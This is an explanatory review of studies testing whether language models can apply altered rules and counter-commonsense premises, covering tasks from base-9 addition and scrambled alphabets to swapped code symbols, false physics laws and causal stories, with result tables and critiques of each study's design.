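| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Placing three objects in a room | Compass turned by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set of cards in the game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
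| Naming a note in a well-known melody | A different key | 64% | 45% | 94% |
| Judging logical arguments | Premises made false | 99% | 83% | 97% |

The other four tasks were writing programs, finding the subject and verb in sentences with an altered word order, drawing objects upside down or on their sides, and fingering chords on retuned guitars and ukuleles. GPT-4 did worse on the changed version of each.

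GPT-4 scored 54% on 400 chess openings under the changed rule. Half the openings were legal, so this is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing. In ordinary chess, once White's king's pawn has advanced, the bishop beside the king can move one square diagonally to e2. Under the changed rule, a knight starts on the bishop's square and cannot make that move. GPT-4 always identified the pieces' starting squares correctly but could hardly use them to judge whether an opening was legal.

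The compass task comes closest to a pure reversal, because turning the compass by 180° swaps north with south and east with west. GPT-4 could state the new directions perfectly, but it placed only 36% of individual objects correctly and got all three right only 9% of the time. The ordinary compass gives a wrong position for every object, so GPT-4 got the correct placements either by applying the new directions or by guessing.

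GPT-4 scored 90% on the base-9 check, so it may have partly misunderstood base 9, but that would not fully explain its 39% on two-digit sums. Half the check questions required a carry, so even if all the mistakes were on those, GPT-4 carried correctly 80% of the time. A two-digit sum needs at most two carries, so at that rate it would still get about 64% of sums right (0.8 × 0.8). For weaker models, the checks often do not rule out misunderstanding. GPT-3.5 got 94% of the simple programming questions right with the usual numbering and 26% when list positions were numbered from 1, so its failures on harder programs are weak evidence about its reasoning.

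Thinking step by step did not reliably help GPT-4. It raised accuracy from 79% to 98% with the ordinary compass but lowered it from 34% to 13% when Wu and colleagues reassigned the four directions at random. Worked examples helped more. With 16 in the prompt, GPT-4 got 88% of base-9 sums right, and the accuracy gap between base 10 and base 9 shrank from 60 points to about 12.

Researchers can also misjudge what a model's default is. PaLM 2 scored 95% with north and south swapped, but only 84% with the compass the researchers had chosen as the default. Some graphics software measures height up from the bottom of the picture and some measures down from the top, so a model may have learned both conventions.

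### Why the answer was not "reasoning" or "reciting"

GPT-4's scores on the default and changed versions of a task tended to rise and fall together. In the card game SET, with one card left to find, GPT-4 succeeded 100% of the time under the usual rule and 61% under the altered one. With two cards to find, it scored 24% and 6%, and with three, 15% and 3%. Models that were better at the default version of a task were usually better at the changed version too. Wu and colleagues concluded that the question in their title has no either-or answer, since a model can reason and recite to different degrees on the same task.

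I think the correlation is weak evidence that GPT-4 uses related methods for the two versions. Finding three cards takes more searching than finding one under any rule, so the scores could fall together even if the methods were unrelated.

Every base-9 sum in the test has a different answer in base 10, so a model that only recited base-10 answers would score zero. GPT-4 must have adapted to the new rule to some extent, because it scored 39%. Its results on longer sums suggest that memory or practice also mattered. Going from two digits to four reduced its accuracy from 98% to 83% in base 10, but from 74% to 9% in base 16.

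### Alphabets in a new order

A *letter-string analogy* shows one string changing, such as *abcd* to *abce*, and asks how another, such as *ijkl*, should change. Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu took GPT-3's success on these problems as evidence that it could reason by analogy. Their critics suspected that the model was relying on an alphabet it had seen many times.

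*Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 and people with a scrambled alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n. If *xylk* changes to *xylw* in this alphabet, then *bfzt* should change to *bfzn*. A model that reverts to the ordinary alphabet would answer *bfzu*. Some problems also moved letters two places instead of one.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of order, and an alphabet of symbols. According to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse with these alphabets than with the ordinary one, while people did about equally well with both. When Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter came before or after a given one in the new order, the models were usually right.

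Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to earlier results of this kind in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the models understood the analogies but were bad at counting positions in a list. A model can recall that *m* follows *l* in the ordinary alphabet, but in a scrambled one it has to find the letter in the list and count along. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people. Without code, it did as badly as the critics had found.

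The two sets of results are compatible. The comparison with people shows that a scrambled alphabet is not especially hard for them, and that the unaided GPT models were less robust to the change. The code experiment shows that GPT-4 could identify the pattern in a scrambled alphabet, because it had to express that pattern in a program before the computer could apply it.

Neither result shows that poor counting fully explains GPT-4's errors. A program stores the new alphabet as a list and takes every letter from it, so the ordinary order can't interfere. Code would therefore help whether the problem was poor counting or interference from the familiar alphabet. The comprehension checks don't show which explanation is right either, because naming a neighbouring letter takes only one look-up. Solving an analogy takes several, so small error rates add up.

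An alphabet of unfamiliar symbols requires the same counting but has no usual order that the model might revert to. If models do worse with scrambled letters than with symbols, the likely reason is interference from the usual order. A later study made this kind of comparison with computer programs, on a wider range of models.

### Programs whose symbols change meaning

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the final value of every variable in short programs written in a small version of C. The models were given a complete set of rules for running the programs. In one condition, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that, for example, + meant subtract, − meant add and > meant less than. In another, the rules kept their ordinary meanings but used letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that appears in few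 texts.

Suppose a program sets x to 7 + 2, then sets y to 1 if x > 6 and to 0 otherwise. Normally, x is 9 and y is 1. With + swapped for − and > for <, x is 5, and y is still 1 because 5 is less than 6. A model that applies the new meaning of + but the usual meaning of > will correctly set x to 5 but wrongly set y to 0.

The table shows accuracy on 162 programs, with a median length of 19 lines, that the researchers adapted by hand from coding exercises. All the models reasoned before answering.

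| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B) | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Both altered conditions require a model to use the stated rules instead of memory, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that conflicts with those rules. The DeepSeek model's score fell 18 points with new symbols and 92 with swapped meanings, even though the new symbols lengthened a typical program from 81 tokens to 142. The much larger drop from swapping is strong evidence that these models failed because the old meanings of the symbols interfered.

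Misreading the rules probably doesn't explain the models' errors. Before the main test, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked the models to match single rules with descriptions in plain English, and most were nearly perfect, including when the meanings were swapped. The models had trouble when they had to apply many rules in a row.

Written reasoning made the interference easier to see but did not remove it. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately, it got 25% right under ordinary rules and 5% under swapped ones. When it reasoned first, it got 77% right under ordinary rules and 2% under swapped ones, so the reversal gap grew from 20 points to 75.

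The way the rules were written could also greatly affect scores. QwQ's 7% came from a notation that breaks each calculation into very small steps. With a coarser notation for the same language and the same swaps, QwQ scored 71%, but o3-mini fell from 63% to 41%. A result from one way of stating a rule may not carry over to another.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, had almost no reversal gap on these short programs, but it had one on long, randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines. On the long programs, it scored 69% under ordinary rules, 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 17% and 23%. Most of the loss occurred even with new symbols, which have no conflicting meanings, because keeping track of hundreds of lines of unfamiliar symbols is hard in itself. Swapping meanings lowered scores by only another 6 to 8 points.

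A small gap can also mean that a model fails under every set of rules. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models for a full record of every step, only four of the 11 ever got one completely right. In the finer notation, QwQ scored zero under all three sets of rules, so its reversal gap was zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 32% under ordinary rules and 35% under each altered set.

A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), uses a simpler question to find where models start to fail. The models must predict whether a program finishes or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it broke.

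### Mathematics problems with a false rule

A false rule can also appear inside an ordinary problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Then they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite test problems around rules that contradict standard mathematics.

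The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.80% on ordinary problems to 41.20% on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.20% to 36.00%. The larger model lost more percentage points, but both kept about 55% of their original accuracy.

One problem changes the rule for counting a number's divisors. The usual rule is to add 1 to each exponent in the number's prime factorization and multiply the results. For 12 = 2² × 3¹, this gives 3 × 2 = 6 divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). In the altered problem, the model is told to add the results instead, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. The model found the exponents correctly but still multiplied, and answered 6.

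Some other items are open to objection. One changes the order of operations so that subtraction comes before multiplication, then asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0. The answer key gives 3, with the numerator calculated as 3 × (0 − 2). The model multiplied first and answered 1, which is defensible because many people treat "3x" as a single quantity. Another item defines speed as time divided by distance, but the key still gives the answer in kilometres per hour.

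Flawed problems probably explain only a small part of the drop. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. However, the rewritten problems came from only a subset of the ordinary ones, so the two scores are not based on strictly matched sets.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite knowledge instead of reasoning flexibly. That conclusion is too strong for a model that applied the false rule correctly in 41% of problems. The experiment also can't show whether reinforcement learning made the models more likely to apply standard rules, because the results don't include the same models' scores on the rewritten problems before this training. Those scores might have been just as low, or lower.

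### Finding an altered law of physics

In the tasks so far, the prompt states the new rule. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) hides it, and models have to discover it by experiment. The benchmark alters the mathematical form of 12 real laws of physics to make 108 invented ones. For instance, Newton's law of gravity makes the force between two objects proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. If the altered law used 1/r³, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. A model could detect the change by comparing the force at distances of 1 and 2.

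Each law appears in three settings, on its own, in a simple system and in a complex system, for a total of 324 tasks. In a system, the experiment's output also depends on other equations, which the prompt provides, so the model has to work backwards to isolate the unknown law. An answer counts as correct if its equation has the right form, even if the values of its physical constants are wrong.

| Model | Law alone, least altered | Law alone, most altered | Complex system, least altered | Complex system, most altered |
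|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% |

GPT-5 handled heavily altered laws almost as well as slightly altered ones when it could test them in isolation. Knowing the real law evidently did not stop it from finding a different one. Its accuracy fell much more when the law was part of a complex system than when the law was heavily altered.

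The declines in the other models are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues made the harder laws by adding more alterations to the easier ones, so the harder laws are both further from the real law and more complicated. NewtonBench has no tasks with the real laws unchanged, so nobody can calculate a reversal gap from it. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) would allow that calculation because it includes a simulated room with ordinary physics and 14 others that each change one law.

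When the models could write code, GPT-4.1's overall score rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used code to fit a roughly correct equation and then stopped looking for a better one. Code helped GPT-4 apply a pattern to a scrambled alphabet, but a model searching for a law still has to choose which one to test.

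A model may also fail such a task because it chose poor experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which tests models on hidden laws in simulated worlds, compares two modes to measure how much a model's own choice of experiments affects its success. This comparison distinguishes a model that never varied the distance from one that varied it but misread the results.

### Whether unfamiliar rules are simply harder

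Models may do worse under altered rules because those rules are harder for anyone, which is the main alternative to attributing the errors to a model's prior. Most people would add more slowly in base 9 than in base 10, and would make more mistakes under time pressure. Wu and colleagues expected that people could adapt given enough time, but did not test any. Some of their changes also added work. In SET, any two cards determine exactly one card that completes the set. Under the altered rule, either of two cards would complete it, so a player can no longer work out a single card and look for it.

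Their finding that models add better in base 8 than in base 9 partly answers this question. When GPT-4 answered without writing out its reasoning, it got 82% of base-8 sums right but only 23% of base-9 sums. Sums in base 8 are no easier on paper, but base 8 is used in computing, which can explain the difference. Practice is therefore a likely cause of GPT-4's success in base 8. The result does not show that base 10 was interfering in base 9, because a model could fail there through lack of practice alone.

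The letter-string experiments compare models with people, which directly tests how hard the tasks are for other reasoners. But people and models may find different steps hard, and people can keep looking back at the printed alphabet. Comparing swapped symbols with new ones gives stronger evidence about interference from the familiar rule, because the same model follows unfamiliar rules in both conditions. This comparison rules out unfamiliarity as the main cause of the largest gaps on short programs, but unfamiliarity and length explain most of the loss in performance on long ones.

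Another way to rule out difficulty as the cause of a wrong answer is to make the altered version easier than the original. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. The wolf will eat the goat if the farmer leaves them together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. He needs at least seven crossings. If the boat can carry the farmer and all three, he needs only one. A model that still answers seven has most likely recalled the familiar solution.

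Even then, the model might have treated the boat's size as the user's mistake, so the prompt should state that it is intentional. A further version should keep the small boat and replace the cabbage with a lettuce. The correct answer is still seven crossings, and a model that answers one has learned to change its answer to familiar puzzles without checking whether the rules have changed.

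## Passages whose facts contradict common sense

If a passage says that a house is inside a light bulb, readers infer that the bulb is bigger than the house, because they know that things fit only inside bigger things. To understand the passage, they have to accept the odd fact and combine it with ordinary facts that the passage doesn't state. Several groups of researchers have given language models passages in which an object's size, an event's plausibility or a cause's effect runs against expectation, then asked what follows.

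### Early tests, 2021 to 2023

*Are Rotten Apples Edible?* (Do and Pavlick, 2021) tested BERT and related models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. To find words that BERT-large associated with a noun regardless of context, Do and Pavlick gave it both "The apple is ___" and "The apple is not ___", and kept the words it suggested for both. Crowd workers then supplied an adjective for an exceptional case, such as "inedible", and wrote a pair of sentences that differed in one word. The model should prefer "edible" if Zeke calls the apple delicious and "inedible" if he calls it rotten.

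BERT-large chose the right adjective in 89.8% of the usual cases but only 18.4% of the exceptions. People scored 91.1% and 90.2%. A model that ignored Zeke would choose the same adjective in both cases and get exactly one of each pair right, so its two scores would add up to 100%. BERT-large's add up to 108%, so the share of pairs in which it got both right was only 8 percentage points higher than the share in which it got both wrong.

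The exceptions were bound to be hard for BERT-large, because Do and Pavlick kept only items on which it preferred the usual adjective without context. They did not use the other 11 models to select the full set, but those models did little better on the exceptions, scoring 19% to 32%. Training a smaller BERT only on exceptions raised its score on new exceptions but lowered its score on the usual cases, because it had learned to reverse the expected relationship too often.

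Li and colleagues, in *Counterfactual reasoning*, compared the probabilities that models gave to two endings. In one item, the premise is that cats had liked vegetables, and the endings have families feeding them either carrots or fish. On a large set of automatically generated items, GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the ending that fitted the premise 71.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% without any context.

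GPT-3 might have chosen "carrots" only because the word "vegetables" was nearby. To test this, Li and colleagues kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right ending. GPT-3's preference for endings like "carrots" fell to 28.0%. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and MPNet it fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points, and for BERT it rose by 5, so these four models were mostly responding to the cue word. GPT-3's result is less secure than it looks, because on hand-written items its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%, apparently a difference of four items out of 32.

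Models that more strongly preferred "fish" without any context tended to be better at switching to "carrots". Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has read a lot about what cats eat has also read more about cats in imaginary situations. If so, a strong prior does not always make a reversal harder.

*Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) uses sentences that imply which of two objects is larger. In an ordinary sentence, someone finds a key in a key box. In one that contradicts common sense, he finds a monitor there. The 1,112 sentences came from 139 templates. Some contain "in" or "into", and in the rest the reader has to infer the sizes from other words, usually a verb such as "contains" or "fills".

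| | Ordinary contexts | Contrary contexts | Contrary, with "in" or "into" | Contrary, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85.6% | 41.5% | 56.7% | 29.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.2% | 41.3% | 46.7% | 36.9% |
| BERT-large | 50.0% | 52.1% | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| People | 81.4% | 79.8% | 82.9% | 76.9% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3 scored 29.6%, far below that, so it usually gave the answer that would be right in the real world. Prepositions probably helped because "in" nearly always marks the larger object in the same way, whereas each verb has to be understood separately. BERT-large beat GPT-3 on contrary contexts only because it was close to guessing throughout and had no bias toward the real-world answer.

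Some of the sentences are less clear than the one about the monitor. "A marble fills a bin" counts as ordinary, although a marble big enough to fill a bin would be extraordinary. People scored only 79.1% even when comparing the objects without any context, so most of their errors probably came from carelessness or doubtful items rather than from the strange contexts.

### Making an unlikely sentence more likely

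A context can affect a model without changing which answer it prefers. To detect smaller effects, researchers compare the probability of the same sentence in different contexts. Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." This is odd on its own but sensible if she has dressed up as a canary for Halloween. Let S be the odd sentence, C the context about the costume, and U an unhelpful context, that she is a cute child. Kauf and colleagues checked whether

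P(S | C) > P(S) and P(S | C) > P(S | U).

They tested six models with 7 billion parameters each, from the Mistral, Falcon and MPT families. For the key word alone ("beak"), the first inequality held in 93% to 95% of items and the second in 90% to 99%. For the whole sentence, the first held in 92% to 100%, but the second in only 76% to 84%.

The whole-sentence figures differ because a model multiplies the probabilities of the words, each given all the words before it. The costume makes "beak" much more likely. But after "beak", the model gives other bird parts a higher probability whether or not the context mentions the costume, so the yellow tail is not very unlikely in either context. The gap between the two whole-sentence figures also suggests that almost any preceding sentence about a girl makes another sentence about her more likely. Comparison with an unhelpful context is therefore the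 better test of whether a model has used the information in the context.

The costume points to particular words, but some contexts only suggest that something odd is coming. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests such contexts using passages from experiments on human reading. In some, a character is described as surprising. Mary, for example, never does things the way you would expect, and she digs a hole with a fork. In others, someone recounts a dream, such as one in which she put fresh meat in the closet. With small Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, the surprising character raised the probability of the odd word in 77% to 85% of items, and the dream raised it in 46% to 67%.

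These percentages represent 10 or 11 of 13 items for the character and 11 to 16 of 24 for the dream. The two sets also differ in content: one is about tools and the other about places. The difference, if real, may not be a fault in the models, because strange events are possible in a dream but not certain, whereas someone who never does the expected thing should avoid an expected tool such as a shovel. Dreams also had the weakest effect on people's reading times.

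Raising a word's probability does not necessarily make it the most likely word. Even when Mary was surprising, all nine models that Liu and colleagues tested still tended to give typical tools a higher probability than odd ones. The models could still have given unusual tools more probability in total. Suppose a model gives unusual tools a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over 20 of them. Each has 3%, so a shovel with 10% is more likely than any one of them. A fairer test would add up the probabilities of all the unusual tools.

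Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to reason about how well a word fitted its context and rate the fit from 0 to 100. They report that the expected reversal now appeared, with the fork favoured over the shovel. However, they measured how much the context changed each rating, so if the fork rose from 10 to 50 and the shovel fell from 95 to 70, it would count as a reversal even though the shovel still had the higher rating. According to summaries of their reasoning, the models judged the odd word a poor fit 57% of the time in dreams, compared with 8% for the surprising character.

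### The same causal question with different names

*CLadder*, a 2023 collection of yes-or-no questions, tests whether a model can reason about causes when the names of the things involved don't help. Each question describes what causes what and gives probabilities, and a program calculates the right answer. A simple question might give the rates of lung cancer among smokers and non-smokers, then ask whether smoking makes the disease more likely. The commonsense version uses familiar causes and effects. The anti-commonsense version keeps the structure and numbers but replaces the effect with something unrelated, such as ice cream sales. The nonsense version gives the cause and effect made-up names, such as "xacx" and "msad".

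*From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) reports that GPT-4 originally scored 62.27% on the commonsense questions and 62.03% overall, so the other two versions cannot have lowered its average much. Shrestha and colleagues tested 13 later models on 1,000 commonsense questions and on the same questions with the names changed.

| Model | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
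|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 84.2% | 82.8% |
| o3-mini | 86.3% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 77.3% | 75.9% | 74.2% |

Only the small Llama model depended heavily on familiar names. The type of question affected scores much more than the names did. On the commonsense version, the models averaged 84.4% on questions about association and 66.8% on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if the past had been different. When GPT-4o wrote a program to do the causal calculation, its score on counterfactual questions rose from 70.1% to 92.5%.

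These results are encouraging but reveal little about reversals. Linking smoking to ice cream sales is odd, but few people have a firm belief about the direction of the link, so no strong prior opposes the answer. A reversal would keep lung cancer and change the numbers so that, for example, 20% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers developed it. Smokers would then have the lower risk in these data, and a model that used the numbers would give that answer, while one that relied on memory would answer that smoking raises the risk.

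### Longer chains of strange facts

In *ACCORD*, Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect when the familiar answer competed directly with the right one. They took multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and added false statements that lead to one of the answers. One question asks where someone leaving the planet ends up first, and the usual answer is "outer space". The added statements put each option inside some other object, then specify which of these objects is near the planet.

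In the version that supports the usual answer, outer space is part of a watch, and the watch is near the planet. Another option, "pay debts", is part of a forest that is not near the planet. The opposing version moves the "not", so the forest is near the planet, the watch isn't, and "pay debts" becomes the expected answer. Both versions are equally long and contain equally absurd objects, so if a model does worse on the second, strangeness alone cannot explain the difference.

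GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all from 2024, did significantly worse when the statements opposed the usual answer. Roewer-Després and colleagues varied the number of statements that models had to link from one to five. Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer, whether or not the statements opposed the usual answer, but when they did, it soon fell below chance. This suggests that the models defaulted to the familiar answer, since models that had only lost track of the chain would have scored close to chance. Extra statements that were not part of the chain lowered accuracy much less.

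Some of the reasoning in these items is doubtful. A place near the planet is not necessarily the first one a traveller reaches, and "pay debts" is not a place. A reader could understand every statement and still choose "outer space" as the only sensible option. Roewer-Després and colleagues did not test people, but they expect crowd workers with the usual time limits to do poorly.

### Stories in which causes have unexpected effects

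A story in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) states every causal link outright: a woman's stressful job stops her from sleeping, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness sharpens her mind. If asked whether the job made her happier, a reader of this story should answer yes, although most people would expect the opposite in real life.

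The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, also built stories from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. A language model wrote some of these stories, and others joined together real sentences from the database. To find conflicts with a model's prior, they asked the model whether one event typically affects another, and whether such an effect would be atypical. They counted a conflict when it answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The table gives the main results, which appear to be for GPT-4o.

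| Sentences in the story | No conflict, direct question | Conflict, direct question | Conflict, step-by-step reasoning | Conflict, answer taken from the model's own causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 99.8% | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Taken from the web | 90.9% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model arranged the events in a causal chain instead of answering the question, and the researchers counted each event as a cause of every later event. The high scores show that the model could recover the order of events from stories that it failed to use when asked directly.

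This task was easier because the prompt stated that the events formed a single chain, so the model did not have to decide whether each link was believable. The stories also mentioned the events in causal order, so the model could have copied that order. But copying does not fully explain the results, because the chains were about as accurate for other stories told from effect to cause. Direct answers were less accurate for those stories because the models tended to treat whichever event came first as the cause. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a backward story together with the chain it had extracted, the improvement disappeared.

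Misunderstanding the instructions is unlikely to explain the errors on the CauseNet stories, because the prompt called each one a "hypothetical narrative" and asked what was true according to it. But in the stories made of real sentences, neighbouring sentences may describe unrelated events. In one example, the first sentence links higher prices to reduced demand in general, and the next is about soybean and corn exports. The intended chain is that higher prices reduce demand, which then lowers prices, but a careful reader might deny that the passage shows this. Such breaks are probably more common where the overall link seems odd, so the 52.1% may exaggerate the effect of the model's prior.

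Most of the CauseNet conflicts are also not known to be reversals. In one, the erosion of a stream's bank raises prices. That link is unexpected, but nobody expects erosion to lower prices. The stressful-job story is a better test because it reverses the usual effect.

### Premises that add to or contradict what a model knows

The 2025 study by Yamin and colleagues used a single stated link instead of a story. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored about 50% on contradicting premises. GPT-5 was in its "Thinking" mode, so its low score did not come from having to answer without reasoning. In another condition, the premise added new information, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health. Accuracy in this condition was between 60% and 75%.

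Both prompts told the models to accept the premise, beginning with "Assume that" and then stating the link. The question was whether one event "logically" causes another, which is an awkward word for the Timmy item, since eating vegetables usually helps a child's health but does not guarantee it. The direct prompt also included the line "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context." A model needs outside knowledge to connect vegetables with health, but when the premise contradicts common sense, the same line could be read as permission to use the knowledge that the premise was meant to replace. The step-by-step prompt left this line out, and accuracy under contradiction was still close to 50%, so the line cannot be the main cause of the errors.

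A more serious problem is that the prompt stated a new link without removing the old one. Yamin and colleagues describe a contradicting premise as one that replaces a link in the model's knowledge with another. Because the old link remains, the item about rain, deserts and cactuses has no determinate answer. Heavy rain could make deserts expand and still harm cactuses in other ways. Yamin and colleagues do not print the answer they expected, but their account of the task implies that heavy rain promotes cactus growth. The prompt could settle the matter by adding that rain affects cactuses in no other way.

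The published examples do not show how many items have this flaw. The researchers' instructions for generating contradictions give the example of obesity leading to weight loss, which is a direct reversal. But a question about a later consequence, such as whether obesity then lowers blood pressure, could still be ambiguous, because obesity might lower it through the lost weight while raising it in other ways.

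Even with perfect items, a score of 50% would not reveal what the models were doing. Yamin and colleagues name two kinds of failure, ignoring the context and following it blindly, but do not report how often each occurred. If the right answer always contradicts the prior, a model that ignores every premise scores 0% and one that follows every premise scores 100%, whether or not it understands them. A score of 50% could come from guessing, or from accepting half of the premises and rejecting the rest. Asking each question several times would help distinguish these, because a model that was guessing would change its answer to the same item.

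GPT-5 was almost perfect on the questions with irrelevant context, so a premise alone did not make it guess. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning raised its accuracy on added information to about 90%, but helped only slightly with contradictions. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch had the opposite problem and relied too much on the premise.

GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model that any of these studies tested. Rerunning the tests on models from late 2026 would be more informative with repaired items. Testers could ask about the cactuses twice, once with the premise that heavy rain expands deserts and affects cactuses in no other way, and once with an equally strange but unrelated premise, such as that iron rusts faster in dry air. Heavy rain should increase the number of cactuses in the first case and damage them in the second. A model that ignores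 premises would get only the second right, and a model that reverses its answer after any strange premise would get only the first right.

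## Published studies whose effects differ in sign between settings

A tester who invents a premise about rain and cactuses also has to work out the right answer, and may get it wrong. Testers can instead use published cases of effect modification in which the same policy helps in one place and harms in another. The answers come from measurements, and the mechanisms are real, so a model can use what it has learned about how people behave.

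The model may remember the study, though. Unlike an invented passage, the description of the place doesn't state the relationship, so the model has to predict the effect. If it follows its prior, it has predicted poorly, but it has not ignored an instruction. If the description leaves out the condition that mattered, even a perfect reasoner could get the answer wrong.

### A fine that increased lateness, and one that reduced it

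Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late. They counted late pickups for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels (just under $3) for arriving ten or more minutes late. They removed the fine twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from their figures for each centre.

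| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, and removing it did not bring lateness back down. In Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation, parents could at first suspect that repeated lateness would eventually lead to something serious, such as losing their child's place, because their contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it. Once the centre introduced a small fine, they had reason to believe that this was the worst that could happen, and they still believed it after the fine was removed.

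Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, describe a fine for late pickups that had the opposite effect to the one in Haifa. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, introduced it at its 32 after-school centres in 2013, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin point to three differences from Haifa: the town consulted parents first, justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and set the amount according to the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen.

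The French evidence is weaker because it compares one year with the next and has no control group. Parents in Asnières were also late less often before either fine began, at about 0.6% of pickups, compared with roughly 5% in the six Haifa centres, assuming every child there attended five days a week. The two places differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference reversed the effect.

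### Predicting an effect in a new setting

Lee and colleagues used the published findings in EconCausal to build a test from many such comparisons. Each finding consists of a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting in at most 100 words, and one of four labels: the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect, or had mixed effects.

Lee and colleagues tested whether models can judge when a finding carries over to another setting. They matched 415 pairs of findings with comparable treatments and outcomes, each pair drawn from two papers, one of which cites the other. They gave the model one finding in full, including its label, and asked it to predict the label for the other setting. The labels agree in 291 pairs and differ in 124, so copying the given label scores 70.12%.

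Only 50 of the 124 disagreements are between a positive and a negative effect. In the rest, at least one study found a mixed effect or no statistically significant effect. A small study can miss an effect that a large one detects, so some of these pairs may involve no real difference between the settings.

The 19 models that Lee and colleagues tested averaged 74.75%, less than five points better than copying. The models scored 87.74% when the labels matched and 44.27% when the labels differed. The table shows six of the models, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. For the last column, the researchers replaced the label of the finding shown with a false one.

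| Model | All pairs | Labels differ | False label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 39.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 13.7% | 28.9% |

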